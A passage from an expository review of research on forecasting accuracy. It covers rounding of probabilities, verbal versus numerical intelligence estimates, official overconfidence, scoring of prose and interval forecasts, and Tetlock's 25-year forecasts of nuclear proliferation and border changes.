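By the study's measure, her score is 25% worse, but she keeps 86% of her advantage over someone who always says 50%. That person scores 0.25, which her exact forecast improved on by 0.16 and her rounded one improves on by 0.1375. For a well-calibrated forecaster, rounding worsens the expected score by the square of the distance the forecast moves, here 0.15² = 0.0225, so small movements have very little effect. Seven equal bins would move her forecast from 90% to about 93% and worsen her expected score by less than 0.001.

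The study supports the conclusion that exact probabilities contain information that coarse ones lose, even in world politics, where many scholars had assumed that extra digits were arbitrary. But for ordinary forecasters, a seven-step scale keeps nearly all of that information, and going from two bins to seven matters far more than going from seven to a hundred. If everyone's average score of 0.153 became 1.9% worse, it would be about 0.156, which keeps roughly 97% of the gain over always saying 50%.

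### Where precision mattered most

Most of the accuracy that superforecasters lost through rounding came from forecasts at the ends of the scale. When Friedman and colleagues looked at each of the seven equal bins separately, rounding the "remote" and "almost certain" forecasts made superforecasters' scores 86% worse on average, compared with only 1.8% for those in the "even chance" bin. This explains why the 2015 scale, which has narrow steps at the ends, reduced their accuracy so much less than equal steps did.

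Wide steps at the ends of the scale are also a problem for readers whose decision threshold lies inside one. An ambassador might stay if the chance of an attack on the embassy is 1% and evacuate if it is 14%, but both chances count as "remote" on the scale with equal steps.

For everyone else, precision at the extremes sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Rounding all forecasters' most extreme predictions made the average score 3.4% worse but the median score slightly better. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, which penalises misplaced near-certainty much more severely, rounding improved both. Many people who said 1% or 99% would have scored better with a more moderate forecast.

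Friedman and colleagues also checked whether the results came from easy questions. They excluded the 109,240 forecasts that were made within two weeks of a question's closing date and gave a probability of 5% or less, or 95% or more. They then divided the rest by time horizon into three groups of 259,696 and found broadly the same pattern in each.

To compare types of question, the researchers looked for the smallest number of bins at which they could no longer detect a loss of accuracy in the median forecast. The average was 6.1 bins, but 42% of questions needed more than seven, so the official seven-bin scale was too coarse for them. Knowing a question's region or topic did little to help predict whether it needed more than seven bins.

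They applied the same test to people. The average superforecaster could use about 11 bins. People who had received the hour of training could use roughly two-thirds of a bin more than similar people who hadn't, and working in a team added about half a bin. Education, numeracy and scores on reasoning tests made no detectable difference once the researchers allowed for accuracy. This doesn't fit Kent's division of people into mathematicians and poets very well.

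These thresholds depend partly on the amount of data. A small loss is easier to detect in a larger sample, which is one reason people who answered more questions tended to get higher thresholds. With more data, the average of 6.1 would probably have been higher, so the thresholds aren't fixed limits on what anyone can know about politics.

### What the study could not test

Forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before the question closed. The results were stable across the time spans studied, but they can't show whether anyone can tell 60% from 65% when forecasting ten years ahead, let alone decades ahead. Precision is probably worth less over those periods, since even the superforecasters would have less evidence to use.

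Rounding also only imitates the use of words. It is accurate only if readers take "likely" to mean the middle of the official range. Readers disagree about such phrases, so they would lose more information than the rounded scores suggest. But forecasters who have to choose a phrase may think differently from those who choose a number, and might even judge better. Friedman and colleagues couldn't test this because everyone in the project had used numbers.

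The most important limit for long-range forecasting is that IARPA had defined every event clearly enough to settle the outcome. The study therefore measured the effect of coarse probabilities, but not of vague events or deadlines, as with Iran "eventually backing down".

### Do numbers create an illusion of rigour?

Intelligence officials also worry that numbers make forecasts seem more precise than they are. In 2007 the National Intelligence Council explained that it avoided exact numbers because they "would imply more rigor than we intend". A more accurate forecast could lead to a worse decision if policymakers mistake an analyst's guess for a measurement.

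Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) derived testable predictions from this worry in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*. If numbers create an illusion of rigour, people who see them should be more willing to approve a risky operation, or should react more strongly to both good and bad news. They should also be less interested in waiting for more information.

The researchers tested these predictions on 407 national security officials at two US military colleges, most of them officers of about the rank of colonel, and on a larger group of people recruited online. Participants read about proposed operations. In one, Islamic State was holding three American aid workers, possibly at a compound in Syria, and special forces had rehearsed a rescue. Some participants read that it was "likely" that the hostages were there and "very likely" that the soldiers could then bring them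 out alive. Others read that the chances were 65% and 80%. Everyone rated their support for the raid and their support for waiting on seven-point scales.

None of the predictions came true. At one college, officials who read numbers supported the raid less than those who read words (an average of 4.52 against 5.33) and supported waiting more (4.11 against 3.14). The online participants were also more cautious when they read numbers. At the other college, where officials read about three different operations, numbers made little difference to their support overall.

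The experiment is good evidence that numbers don't make officials reckless, but weaker evidence that they make officials wiser, because it isn't clear that the numbers made people think more carefully. The numbers may have made the arithmetic easier. A 65% chance that the hostages are there and an 80% chance of rescuing them if they are make a 52% chance of success, which is less encouraging than "likely" and "very likely" sound together. The two groups may also have read about different risks. The raid was "unlikely" to harm civilians in one version and had a 35% chance of doing so in the other. An earlier review of how people interpret such phrases put "unlikely" at about 16%. Participants who read words saw the seven-step scale, but if they still read "unlikely" in the usual way, they were judging a safer raid.

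Numbers did less well in a second experiment. Participants estimated the chances that 35 statements were true, using either percentages or the seven phrases. Most were about facts, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, and five were forecasts. The officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used phrases, because they gave more extreme answers and the added certainty was often mistaken.

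This result doesn't contradict the rounding study, because the two measured different things. To compare the groups fairly, the researchers converted all the answers, including the percentages, to the same seven steps. That removed any advantage the percentages might have had from being finer. The comparison therefore showed only how the answer format affected people's judgement, and people were bolder when they answered with numbers.

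The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends on what participants meant by the phrases. Under other reasonable interpretations, the officials' gap fell to 6% or 8%. The gap also came mainly from the worst forecasters. Among officials with above-median accuracy, the researchers found no significant difference between words and numbers. An agency that switched to percentages would therefore do well to train its analysts and score their forecasts, as the Good Judgment Project did.

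### Overconfidence in words and numbers

More recent evidence suggests that expressing forecasts in words does little to prevent overconfidence. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports surveys of 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who made 63,130 judgements between 2015 and 2023. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

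The officials did much worse than the Good Judgment Project's volunteers. When the volunteers gave an event an 80% chance, it happened about 75% of the time, but when the officials gave a statement an 80% chance of being true, it was true only 55% of the time. The two groups answered different questions, so some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty. But 68% of the officials would have scored better by answering 50% to every question.

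Officials who answered in words had the same problem. Of the statements they called "almost certain", 32% were false. They did better with statements they called a "remote" chance, 12% of which were true. Friedman suspected that people find it easier to think of reasons why a claim might be true than why it might be false, and tested this by asking different officials opposite versions of the same question. Some estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than Islamic State since 2010, and others estimated the chance of the reverse. The two answers should add up to about 100%, but across 280 such questions the totals averaged 110%.

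Rounding can improve the forecasts of people this overconfident. If claims at 90% are true only 57% of the time, their average Brier score is about 0.35. Moving them all to 75% lowers it to about 0.28. That makes these officials about a fifth more accurate, although the same change made the well-calibrated forecaster a quarter less accurate. The officials would do slightly better still if they said 50%.

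Coarse categories are a poor solution, though, because they penalise good forecasters in order to restrain bad ones. Feedback can help the bad ones directly. Friedman had a randomly chosen group of officials spend about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their average score was 0.274, better than the 0.291 of officials who hadn't seen the information, and almost all of the improvement came from being less certain. Both groups still did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%.

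The surveys recorded quick judgements, mostly about present facts. Officials were even more overconfident in the 2,546 judgements that were forecasts, but they had answered those quickly too. An analyst who spends weeks on a report, and has colleagues to challenge it, may do considerably better.

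## Scoring intelligence forecasts written in ordinary prose

The volunteers in the Good Judgment Project and the officials in Friedman's surveys answered questions that researchers had written. Intelligence analysts usually choose which events to forecast and describe them in their own words, so nobody can calculate a Brier score directly from a published report. A sceptic who agrees with Popper might say that such reports are too vague to be proved wrong. Lehner and colleagues tested that claim by trying to score 14 of them.

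Nine of the documents were annual forecasts by Stratfor. Three came from Jane's, a publisher best known for covering the world's military forces. The other two were declassified summaries of National Intelligence Estimates, the joint reports of the US intelligence agencies. Most of the documents were about Iran, Iraq, South Africa or Sudan.

### Turning prose into probabilities

The researchers began by listing the future events that each document mentioned. They kept the original wording, even where it was extremely vague, but left out conditional forecasts such as "if the talks fail, sanctions will follow".

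Next, at least three readers wrote down the probability that the document implied for each event, regardless of their own beliefs. The researchers supplied a deadline where the document gave no clear one, and averaged the readers' answers.

Other people, who had seen neither the document nor the readers' probabilities, researched whether each event had happened. These raters could answer true, false or "I don't know", or say which way they leaned. If one rater reached a verdict and the other didn't disagree, the researchers accepted that verdict. They then scored the averaged probabilities against the verdicts, as they would any numerical forecasts.

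One of their examples comes from the January 2007 estimate on Iraq. The agencies wrote that the involvement of Iraq's neighbours was "not likely to be a major driver of violence", because the country's internal conflict would sustain itself. The researchers defined the predicted event as outside actors not being a major driver of violence between January 2007 and July 2009. One reader thought the text implied a probability of 80%, another said 85%, and a third gave no answer, so the average was 83%. One rater judged the statement false and the other didn't know, so the outcome counted as 0 and the forecast got an error of 0.83.

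A lot of judgement went into that 0.83. The agencies never gave a figure or defined "major driver", and a single rater decided the outcome. Whether the method works depends on how often different people make the same judgements.

### How well people agreed

The researchers listed 237 events, and most readers gave a numerical probability from the text for all but one of them.

The intraclass correlation was 0.70 for the 201 events that all three regular readers answered. This is the share of the variation in the readers' numbers that came from differences between events rather than between readers. It would be 1 if the readers always gave identical numbers, and about 0 if their numbers had nothing to do with the event. The average of three such readers is more reliable, at about 0.88 by the standard formula. Some readers still gave consistently higher numbers than others, with two of them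 averaging 71% and 62%.

The readers agreed more than research on words like "likely" would suggest, perhaps because they had the whole document for context. They also had similar backgrounds, as all worked for the MITRE Corporation and most had years of experience in intelligence or policy. Ordinary readers might have agreed less.

When two raters both gave a verdict, they agreed 79% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, each rater was right about 88% of the time. Raters' mistakes usually make good forecasts look slightly worse. For example, if 75% of a set of events happened, raters who are right 90% of the time will report that about 70% did. Lehner and colleagues corrected for this and found that the results changed very little. But two raters who consult the same newspapers, or read a vague phrase the same way, may make the same mistake, which the correction would not account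 for.

### What the documents got right

The raters' verdicts settled 187 of the 237 events, of which 115 had happened and 72 had not. Grouping the events by inferred probability, to the nearest 10%, gives this picture:

| Inferred probability | Events | Happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–30% | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| 40–60% | 43 | 17 | 40% |
| 70% | 29 | 17 | 59% |
| 80% | 34 | 29 | 85% |
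| 90–100% | 57 | 46 | 81% |

On average, the share of events that happened differed from the inferred probability by 0.11, which is good calibration for political forecasts. The gap was roughly 0.15 in Tetlock's earlier research, in which political experts gave numerical probabilities for clearly defined events.

These counts give a Brier score of about 0.196. Someone who knew in advance that 61% of the events would happen, and gave each one a probability of 61%, would have scored 0.237. The documents were therefore only modestly informative.

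The forecasts look worse when measured by the average gap between the inferred probability and the outcome. This gap was 0.356, compared with the 0.50 anyone could get by always saying 50%. Lehner and colleagues attribute this to what analysts choose to mention. Analysts have little space and want to discuss difficult questions, so they leave out things that are almost certain. A Stratfor forecast is unlikely to mention, for example, that Iran will still have a government in December. Analysts also prefer to write about what they expect to happen rather than what they don't. As a result, 61% of the resolved forecasts had inferred probabilities of about 70% to 90%.

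Forecasts in that range have a large average error even if their calibration is perfect. If events with a 75% probability happen 75% of the time, the average error is

0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375

A perfectly calibrated author who published the same mix of probabilities as the 14 documents would expect an average error of about 0.32, so most of the documents' average error of 0.356 came from that mix. The analysts could have lowered their average error by adding dozens of obvious forecasts, without knowing any more about the world.

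This explains the high error, but it doesn't show that the authors were good at telling likely events from unlikely ones. The average inferred probability was 74% for events that happened and 52% for those that didn't. Lehner and colleagues compared the documents with 580 numerical forecasts by intelligence analysts, which Mandel, Barnes and Hannigan had studied in 2009. The two sets were about equally well calibrated, but the numerical forecasts were much better at distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't, scoring 0.58 on an index of this ability, compared with 0.24 for the documents. The difference may be due to the authors' choice of events, or to analysts knowing more than their prose conveys.

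Stratfor's 2011 forecast for Iran and Iraq did badly. That may have been bad luck in an unusual year, but it is still the strongest evidence that a forecast written in ordinary prose can be specific enough to be wrong. The 20 events that happened had an average inferred probability of 32%, while the 8 that didn't happen averaged 50%. The forecast's average error was 0.625, so a reader would have done better to believe the opposite of whatever it implied.

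### The 50 events that nobody could settle

The sceptic is still right about some of the forecasts. The raters couldn't determine whether 50 of the 237 events (21%) had happened, even under a rule that let one person's verdict decide.

The 2007 estimate on Iraq, for example, described Turkey as "determined to eliminate the safe haven" that a Kurdish group had in northern Iraq. That wording leaves open whether Turkey would succeed, and the three readers put the implied chance that it would at 70%, 50% and 30%. The two raters then disagreed about whether Turkey had done it.

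Unsettled events were more common in the commercial forecasts. They made up 42 of the 166 events (25%) in the documents from Stratfor and Jane's, compared with 8 of the 71 (11%) in the two official estimates.

These gaps could make the documents look better calibrated than they were. Suppose an analyst writes clearly when she is sure and vaguely when she isn't. Raters will score her clear forecasts and give up on many of the others, so her results will mainly reflect the forecasts she was sure of. Nobody knows whether the analysts who wrote these documents did this, and the calibration figures can't rule it out.

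The method measures what experienced readers took a forecast to mean, rather than what the analysts meant by it. The readers' interpretation is often what matters for decisions. If analysts write "a fair chance" to mean 30% and their readers take it to mean 60%, the method scores the forecast as 60%.

Lehner and colleagues suggest a variation that would avoid unsettled events. Researchers would write a list of clear questions and ask readers what probability each document implied for each one. Using the same questions for every document would also make comparisons between documents fair. However, readers would sometimes have to guess an author's view of an event the document never mentioned.

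### Hindsight bias

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was and to remember having expected it, which psychologists call hindsight bias. It can affect a document's readers as well as its author. Readers who know that an event happened may find stronger hints of it in the text and so judge the document more accurate than it was.

The readers read 11 of the 14 documents in 2010, several years after publication. To check for hindsight bias, Lehner and colleagues had them read the other three, Stratfor's forecasts for 2011, in March of that year, when most of the outcomes were still unknown. Hindsight bias should have raised the older documents' scores, but they scored slightly worse. In the four older Stratfor forecasts used for comparison, the average inferred probability was 15 percentage points higher for events that happened than for those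 that didn't. In the 2011 forecasts the difference was 37 points. Calibration was about the same in both sets.

This is reassuring but weak evidence. The comparison involves only three new documents, and Stratfor may have had an easier year. In particular, 14 of the 52 events came from one document on Sudan, where readers correctly inferred very low probabilities for things that didn't happen. The readers also started two months after Stratfor published its forecasts, so they already knew some of the news.

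Hindsight would be a bigger problem for long-range forecasts. The same four steps could be used on a book from 1980 about the world in 2000, but readers today already know that the Soviet Union collapsed. Researchers would need readers who know little about the period, or a text with the names and dates removed.

### Any outcome inside the range counts as a hit

Most people judge whether a past forecast was right by comparing it with the outcome themselves, without separate readers and raters. In *The boundary effect*, Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018) studied how people do this when the forecast is a range.

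In their first experiment, 250 people read about two geologists predicting how far lava would flow from a volcano. Geologist A predicted 25 to 35 km and geologist B predicted 5 to 55 km. Before the eruption, 88% of participants thought A was more certain, and almost as many thought A had the more advanced model. They then learned that the lava had flowed 45, 55 or 65 km. They rated B's forecast as quite correct at 45 km and no less correct at 55 km, the edge of its range, but much less correct at 65 km. They rated A as wrong in all three cases, even though half of them had read that both geologists considered 30 km the most likely distance.

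In the second experiment, one of the two geologists gave a 50% chance that a flood would reach between 4 and 7 km, and the other gave a 90% chance that it would reach between 2 and 9 km. A single forecaster could consistently believe both. But when the water reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, participants rated the wide forecast 6.06 out of 7 for correctness on average and the narrow one only 3.17, even though the narrow forecast implied a 50% chance of a distance outside the 4 to 7 km range.

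Teigen and colleagues use the term "boundary effect" for people's tendency to treat the ends of a range as the line between right and wrong. Forecasters can place those ends wherever they like by claiming more or less certainty, so a forecaster can look more accurate by widening her ranges.

Yaniv and Foster's participants preferred a narrow range that just missed the number of UN members to a very wide one that contained it. This seems to contradict Teigen's findings, but Teigen's participants were rating correctness, while Yaniv and Foster's were choosing the better estimate.

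Vague wording protects a forecaster even more. In a later experiment, Teigen and colleagues described the top of the range as a distance that the flow "can" reach. Participants considered both shorter and longer distances consistent with the forecast.

Statisticians have a fairer way to score a range if it is for a measurable quantity. *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (2025) describes the usual rule, the interval score. The score is the width of the range plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it, and lower is better. The penalty grows with the size of the miss and with how sure the forecaster claimed to be. For a 90% range, it is 20 times the distance from the outcome to the nearer end of the range.

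If both volcano forecasts were 90% ranges and the lava flowed 32 km, A would score 10 and B would score 50, so A would get credit for being more precise. If it flowed 45 km, B would still score 50, but A would score 10 + 20 × 10 = 210. If they had claimed only 50% confidence, the penalty would be 4 times the distance outside the range instead of 20 times, and A and B would tie at 50 for a 45 km flow.

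### Why "10 to 40%" is hard to score

The interval score doesn't work for a range of probabilities, such as a 10 to 40% chance of a coup. The score compares a range with a measured value, such as how far lava has flowed, and nobody can measure the probability of a coup. We can observe only whether the coup happens, and either outcome is compatible with every probability between 10% and 40%.

Forecasters can have good reason to give such a range. *Vague Credence* (Lyon, 2015) uses the example of an urn containing 100 balls, of which 30 are black and the rest are red or blue in unknown proportions. The chance of drawing a black ball is 30%, but the chance of drawing a blue one could be anything from 0 to 70%. A forecaster who says only "35%" for blue hides how little she knows.

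That range is coarse but not vague, because its limits are exact. If someone says that "about 30" of the balls are black, the upper limit becomes unclear too. Lyon argues that most real evidence is vague in this way, because much of it comes from other people's loose descriptions. An interval then only approximates what a reasonable person believes, though often better than a single number does.

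The Brier score rewards forecasters for reporting the single probability they believe. In *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2011; full version 2012), Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane showed that no rule that gives a single number as the score can do the same for probability intervals.

A few attempted rules show why imprecise forecasts are hard to score. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of a coup is between 10% and 40%.

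- Readers could score the middle of her range as if she had said 25%. She would then get the same score for "10 to 40%", "20 to 30%" and "25%", so she would have no reason to choose the honest one.
- They could use whichever end of the range is closer to the outcome. Then "0 to 100%" would always get a perfect score.
- They could use the end that is further away. Her range would score 0.81 if the coup happens and 0.16 if it doesn't, while "25%" would score 0.56 and 0.06. Since 25% does better either way, the rule would reward her for claiming a precision she doesn't have.

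They could also use the closer end and add a penalty for width, as the interval score does. With a penalty of 0.3 times the width, her range would score 0.45 if the coup happens and 0.10 if it doesn't. On average, the range would score better than a report of "25%" if the true chance of a coup is above 25%, and worse if it is below. She believes only that the chance is between 10% and 40%, so she can't tell which report has the better expected score. A different penalty would change that threshold or make one report better on average whatever the true chance.

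The impossibility theorem also matters to philosophers who think that beliefs are rational because they are accurate. One of them, James Joyce, also thought that rational people should often have imprecise beliefs. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler used a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that these two views are incompatible.

### Scoring a range by how people use it

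Recent attempts to get around the theorem take into account the person who will act on the forecast. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, confirmed that no rule works if the forecaster doesn't know how that person will use the range. They then supposed that the decision-maker explains in advance how she will turn the range into a decision, and pays the forecaster a share of whatever she gains by acting on it.

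Announcing one fixed method isn't enough, because if the decision-maker always uses the middle of the range, the forecaster again has no reason to prefer "10 to 40%" to "25%". So the decision-maker announces several methods, such as acting on the bottom of the range, the top, or some point in between, and gives the odds of using each. She picks one at random after receiving the forecast. Every part of the range could now affect the forecaster's pay, and the forecaster can expect to do best only by reporting both ends honestly.

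The solution is ingenious, but its conditions are hard to meet. The decision-maker must be willing to let chance decide how cautious she is. She also needs a range of options graded finely enough that a small difference in probability changes what she does, which she wouldn't have if she could only evacuate an embassy or stay. And she has to pay the forecaster after the outcome, which may be decades away.

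Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, argued that evaluating an interval requires reference to a decision. They assumed a cautious user who picks the action with the best worst case, and scored the forecast by how much that user loses by following it.

Such a user often needs only one number. Someone deciding whether to insure a factory against a coup will treat "10 to 40%" as 40%, while someone offered a bet that pays out if there is a coup will treat it as 10%. Because the number needed depends on the decision, an interval is most useful when the forecaster doesn't know what her readers will have to decide, as with any published forecast.

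Fröhlich and Williamson also found that an interval forecast can lead to the best decisions and still be badly calibrated. They imagined a forecaster who sells insurance against the losses people suffer by following her advice, at a price based on her own forecasts, and called her calibrated if she breaks even in the long run. A forecaster who gives intervals may have to choose between good calibration and good decisions, which go together when she gives single probabilities.

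Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, suggested a simpler check that needs no decision-maker. It adds up the lower ends of many probability intervals, adds up the upper ends, and tests whether the number of events that occurred falls between the two totals. If a forecaster gives each of 20 countries a 10 to 40% chance of a coup, there should be between two and eight coups.

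An honest forecaster can fail this check. If the true chance of a coup in every country was 10% and the coups were independent, fewer than two would occur about 39% of the time. A forecaster can also pass without being useful. Höltgen points out that someone who always says "0 to 100%" can never fail.

Asking for a single number as well as a range would help with this. Lyon recommends using both to show the centre and spread of a belief, and he reports evidence that this makes a group's combined forecasts more accurate. If a forecaster writes "25%, with a range of 10 to 40%", readers can calculate a Brier score for the 25% and check the range along with many others. If she plays safe by widening the range to "0 to 100%", it will pass that check, but the 25% will still count towards her Brier score.

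## Twenty-five-year forecasts of nuclear weapons and borders

Anyone can score a clear 25-year forecast with the Brier formula once the 25 years have passed. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose Good Judgment Project later won IARPA's tournaments, collected such forecasts in 1988 and 1997. The last of them came due in 2022.

### Expert Political Judgment

The 25-year forecasts were a minor part of a much larger project, Expert Political Judgment. Over almost twenty years, Tetlock collected some 28,000 predictions from about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. Most predictions covered the next one to five years. The experts usually divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding steady or gaining at the next election (Collins, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*).

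Gardner and Tetlock (2011) reported in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Statistical models did best. Experts who drew on many ideas, whom Tetlock called "foxes", forecast better than "hedgehogs", who explained everything with one idea. Experts were also overconfident. Tetlock said in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*) that events they were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time.

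During the Brexit campaign, the British politician Michael Gove used these findings to cast doubt on the experts who opposed leaving the European Union. Tetlock called this "a somewhat dangerous misreading" in another interview, 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*. Random guessing was harder to beat than it sounds, because the researchers had chosen three plausible outcomes for each question. If they had also asked whether an economy would grow by a million per cent, the experts would have done far better than random guessing. The experts easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, but they forecast no better inside their own fields than outside them.

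The project's 2005 book had little evidence on long-range forecasting, because few of the 10-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes Tetlock as saying there was "no evidence that geopolitical or economic forecasters can predict anything ten years out" except the obvious and occasional lucky hits. His 25-year results later gave him some reason to change his mind.

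### Choosing events that change slowly

Tetlock and colleagues chose questions of intermediate difficulty, about kinds of event that happened in between 5% and 25% of cases over 25 years. Asking people in 1997 to name the US president of 2022 would have made long-range forecasting look impossible, while asking whether Iceland would build a nuclear bomb would have made it look easy. Tetlock and colleagues compare the task to that of a structural engineer, who can't predict the day a house will slide down a hill but can judge from the slope, the soil and the foundations how fast the risk builds up.

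The forecasts covered new nuclear powers and changes to national borders. Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Both groups judged 21 possible nuclear powers (one of them "any terrorist group"), and the 1997 group also answered 40 questions about border disputes and secession. Four people in the first group and eleven in the second counted as specialists on nuclear weapons because they had worked on them professionally. Nine of the 1997 group were specialists on borders. The specialists were compared with well-educated generalists, not with ordinary members of the public.

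Over 25 years, the answer was yes for 5 of the 42 nuclear questions, a base rate of 12%. India accounted for one of these, since it was on the list only in 1988, and Pakistan and North Korea for two each. Borders changed in 9 of the 40 cases, or 23%. A forecast that Pakistan would declare itself a nuclear power by 2022 is coarse, because it allows any date within 25 years, but it isn't vague, because its meaning is clear.

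### Specialists had an edge on weapons but not on borders

The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The "base rate" column shows the score of someone who used the true frequency for each event class and period as the probability for every case in it.

| | Base rate | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Weapons, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
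| Weapons, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over all three periods, specialists on nuclear weapons averaged 0.034 and generalists 0.057. On borders, both groups beat the base rate. Specialists averaged 0.097 and generalists 0.092, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

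The base rate was hard to beat in that nobody in 1997 knew how many borders would change by 2022. But it gives Sweden and Pakistan the same chance of having nuclear weapons, and any newspaper reader could improve on that. Comparing experts with generalists is therefore the better test of expertise.

The specialists' advantage on weapons came almost entirely from resolution, their ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones. Their score breaks down as

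0.002 (calibration error) + 0.078 (uncertainty) − 0.046 (resolution) = 0.034

The generalists' calibration error was nearly as small, at 0.003, but their resolution was only 0.023. Both groups' probabilities roughly matched how often the events happened, but the specialists were better at telling higher-risk countries from lower-risk ones. On borders, the specialists' resolution was 0.033 and the generalists' 0.038.

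Average 25-year forecasts for individual countries, which Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) published in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators, make the difference easy to see:

| | Specialists | Generalists | Declared and tested by 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 54% | Yes |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | Yes |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | Yes |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | No |
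| Iraq | 37% | 49% | No |
| Saudi Arabia | 6% | 14% | No |
| Japan | 5% | 10% | No |
| Taiwan | 1% | 7% | No |

The specialists raised fewer false alarms than the generalists, although they might have been expected to exaggerate the danger they study. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists.

One specialist wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers, that North Korea was "5 to 10 years away", and that Israel and the United States would make it hard for anyone in the Middle East to build a bomb. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006, nine years after the forecast. Tetlock and colleagues think such judgements may rest on a few questions, such as whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it fears for its survival, and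 whether allies or sanctions could persuade it to stop.

Two commentators have tried to explain why expertise didn't help with borders. Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, suggests that anyone following Iran's nuclear programme in the news will miss technical points that a specialist would catch, whereas border disputes are easier for outsiders to understand. Daniel Treisman argued that borders change for too many different reasons for general knowledge to help much. Both explanations are plausible, but Poast and Treisman already knew the results when they proposed them.

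Error also grew 2.5 times as fast on borders as on weapons, by about 0.005 a year compared with 0.002. But the growth in error on borders overstates how quickly forecasters lost skill. Border changes were more common over 25 years than over 5, which makes a higher Brier score almost unavoidable, and the score from always forecasting the base rate rose nearly as much as the forecasters' score.

A measure that doesn't depend on the base rate still shows a decline. It is the chance that a forecast is higher for a case where the event happened than for one where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. On borders, the score fell from 0.86 for 5-year forecasts to 0.75 for 25-year forecasts. For specialists' forecasts about weapons, it barely changed, from 0.98 to 0.97.

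### How small risks add up

Forecasters had to choose a probability from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. When some complained that this was too crude for unlikely events, the researchers told them to answer zero if they thought the chance was closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. A 4% chance that a country would get the bomb and a one-in-a-million chance were both recorded as zero.

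The Brier score hardly registers this. If the true chance is 4%, saying zero worsens the expected score by 0.04², or 0.0016. But small risks add up over time. Under the compounding formula, 1 − (1 − f)^T, a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war becomes 63.4% over a century. Simply adding up the yearly risks would give 100%, and averaging them would give 1%. Here is the same risk over shorter periods, with the answer a forecaster would have had to choose:

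| Period | Chance at 1% a year | Nearest answer on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.9% | 0 |
| 10 years | 9.6% | 10% |
| 25 years | 22.2% | 20% |
| 50 years | 39.5% | 40% |
| 100 years | 63.4% | 60% |

The scale did little harm over the longer periods, but it made the five-year forecast useless. An answer of zero could stand for any chance up to 5%, and a 5% chance every five years compounds to 64% over a century. Someone who works out the risk for a century from that zero will still get zero. An answer of 20% over 25 years is much more informative, because it puts the yearly risk between about 0.65% and 1.1%.

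So a coarse scale works worst for rare events over short periods, and researchers can fix much of the problem by asking about a longer period or adding steps near zero. Tetlock and colleagues now recommend dropping the steps and instead asking whether an event will ever happen, then by what date it becomes 25%, 50% or 75% likely.

The zeros caused more trouble under a second scoring rule, the logarithmic rule, where a forecaster's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. A zero for something that happens gets an infinite penalty. To avoid this, the researchers counted every zero as 1%, which makes the penalty 4.6. Counting it as 0.1% would have made the penalty 6.9, and the forecasters' answers can't be used to decide which value is fairer.

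### Did forecasters allow for time?

A forecaster who gives a country a 20% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons within five years should give it 36% for ten years and 67% for twenty-five, if the risk stays constant. Most forecasters whose five-year estimate was 10% or more raised their estimates for the longer periods by less than a constant risk implies. Weapons specialists came closest to the constant-risk figures.

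The others may have stuck too closely to their first number, a bias called anchoring. But they may also have had good reasons, because the formula assumes that each year's risk is known and independent of the last. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly risk of nuclear war is equally likely to be zero or 2%. Her average is 1% a year, but her estimate of the chance of war within a century should be 43%, not 63%, because a yearly risk of zero adds up to zero over any period.

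The 1997 group also forecast whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Specialists on proliferation gave average chances of 5% over 10 years, 11% over 25, 29% over 50 and 40% over 100. Compounding their 10-year figure gives 12%, 23% and 40% for the longer periods, which is close to their forecasts. Generalists gave an average of 13% over 10 years, which compounds to 75% over 100, but their average forecast for 100 years was only 42%. Part of that gap arises because compounding an average gives too high a figure when individual forecasts vary widely, as the generalists' did.

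Nobody could choose 5% on the eleven-point scale. The specialists' average and spread match those of an almost even split between answers of 0 and 10%. Averaging can therefore recover some of the detail that a coarse scale removes, but only if some people round up and others round down. If all eleven specialists had believed the chance was 1%, they would all have answered zero, and the average would have been zero too.

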